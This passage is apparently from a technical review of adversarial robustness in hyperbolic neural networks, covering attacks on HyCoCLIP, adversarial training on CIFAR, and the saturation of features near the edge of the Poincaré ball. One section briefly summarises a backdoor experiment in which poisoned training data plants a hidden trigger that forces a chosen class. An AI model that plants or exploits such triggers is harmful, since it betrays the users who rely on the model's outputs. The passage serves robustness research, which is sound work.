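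They also attacked HyCoCLIP, a vision-language model that embeds images and captions in the Lorentz model. Its image encoder is a standard vision transformer, so it isn't fully hyperbolic. The larger version found a correct caption among its first five choices for 72.0% of photographs in the COCO collection. At 3.2/255, FGSM reduced this to 20.1%, the one-step angular attack to 15.0%, PGD to 5.4% and the multi-step angular attack to 4.6%. The attacks ranked similarly when the model had to find the right photograph for a caption. These results extend the pattern to another model and task, but Jo and colleagues didn't separate radial from angular movement here or compare HyCoCLIP with ordinary CLIP.

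Training on angular examples gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network trained this way scored 51.1% under the one-step angular attack, compared with 52.5% for one trained on FGSM examples. On CIFAR-100, the network trained on angular examples scored higher, with 25.7% compared with 23.6%.

How much either kind of training helps is uncertain, because the paper gives conflicting baselines. The table for this experiment lists 8.7% accuracy under FGSM for the CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images, while the main results list 49.6% for the same architecture at what appears to be the same budget. FGSM training raised accuracy under FGSM to 56.6%, a gain of 48 points over the first baseline or 7 points over the second.

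### Sensitivity near the edge

Another possible weakness of hyperbolic networks is that a small change in coordinates covers a large hyperbolic distance near the edge of the ball. Baheri (2025), in *Geometry-Aware Backdoor Attacks*, proves that when c = 1, moving a point x outwards by a small Euclidean distance κ moves it by a hyperbolic distance of at least

κ / (1 − ‖x‖).

A step of 0.01 therefore covers at least 0.1 units at ‖x‖ = 0.9 and at least 0.5 at ‖x‖ = 0.98.

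This matters if an attacker can change the ball coordinates directly. An attacker who changes an image usually changes them through the exponential map, which cancels this effect for radial steps.

Baheri's experiment used news articles placed in the ball at chosen distances from the centre, so it doesn't test learned image features either. The attacker tampered with the training data so that a hidden trigger would make the model predict a chosen class. The trigger succeeded 93% of the time near the centre, 91% in the middle and 97% near the edge, averaged over three trials.

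In a hybrid network, features near the edge have made attacks look less effective. In *Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested a small vision transformer that classifies medical images by their distance from a learned prototype of each class. They trained it with several kinds of classifier, using 50 images per class and five random starts. With a Poincaré classifier and c = 1, 40% to 47% of clean features reached the numerical limit just inside the edge, and the map's median radial slope was about 0.00001 to 0.00003.

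They then used PGD with 20 steps, three random starts and two losses, at a budget of 4/255. On images of abdominal organs, the attack made the Poincaré classifier misclassify 89.4% of the images it had initially classified correctly, compared with 98.1% for a Euclidean prototype classifier and 99.3% for a linear one. The Poincaré classifier was also the least accurate on clean images.

Retraining with c = 0.1 removed both the clipping and the apparent robustness. Attacks on the organ images succeeded 99.3% of the time, up from 89.7% on a slightly different selection of images, and clean performance improved. On the blood-cell and skin-lesion datasets, where attacks had already succeeded more than 90% of the time, the success rate rose by less than one percentage point. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero found usable gradients in every network, so the gradient hadn't vanished completely at c = 1.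 But they ran only gradient attacks, and they don't claim that clipping at the edge was the only cause of the difference.

The Poincaré residual networks of 2023 and 2024 also used c = 0.1, which makes this kind of saturation a less likely explanation for their resistance to one-step attacks. But curvature alone can't rule it out because, in exact arithmetic, features √10 times as long at c = 0.1 occupy the same relative positions in the ball as the original features at c = 1. Ruling it out would require measuring how close those networks' features are to the edge of the ball.
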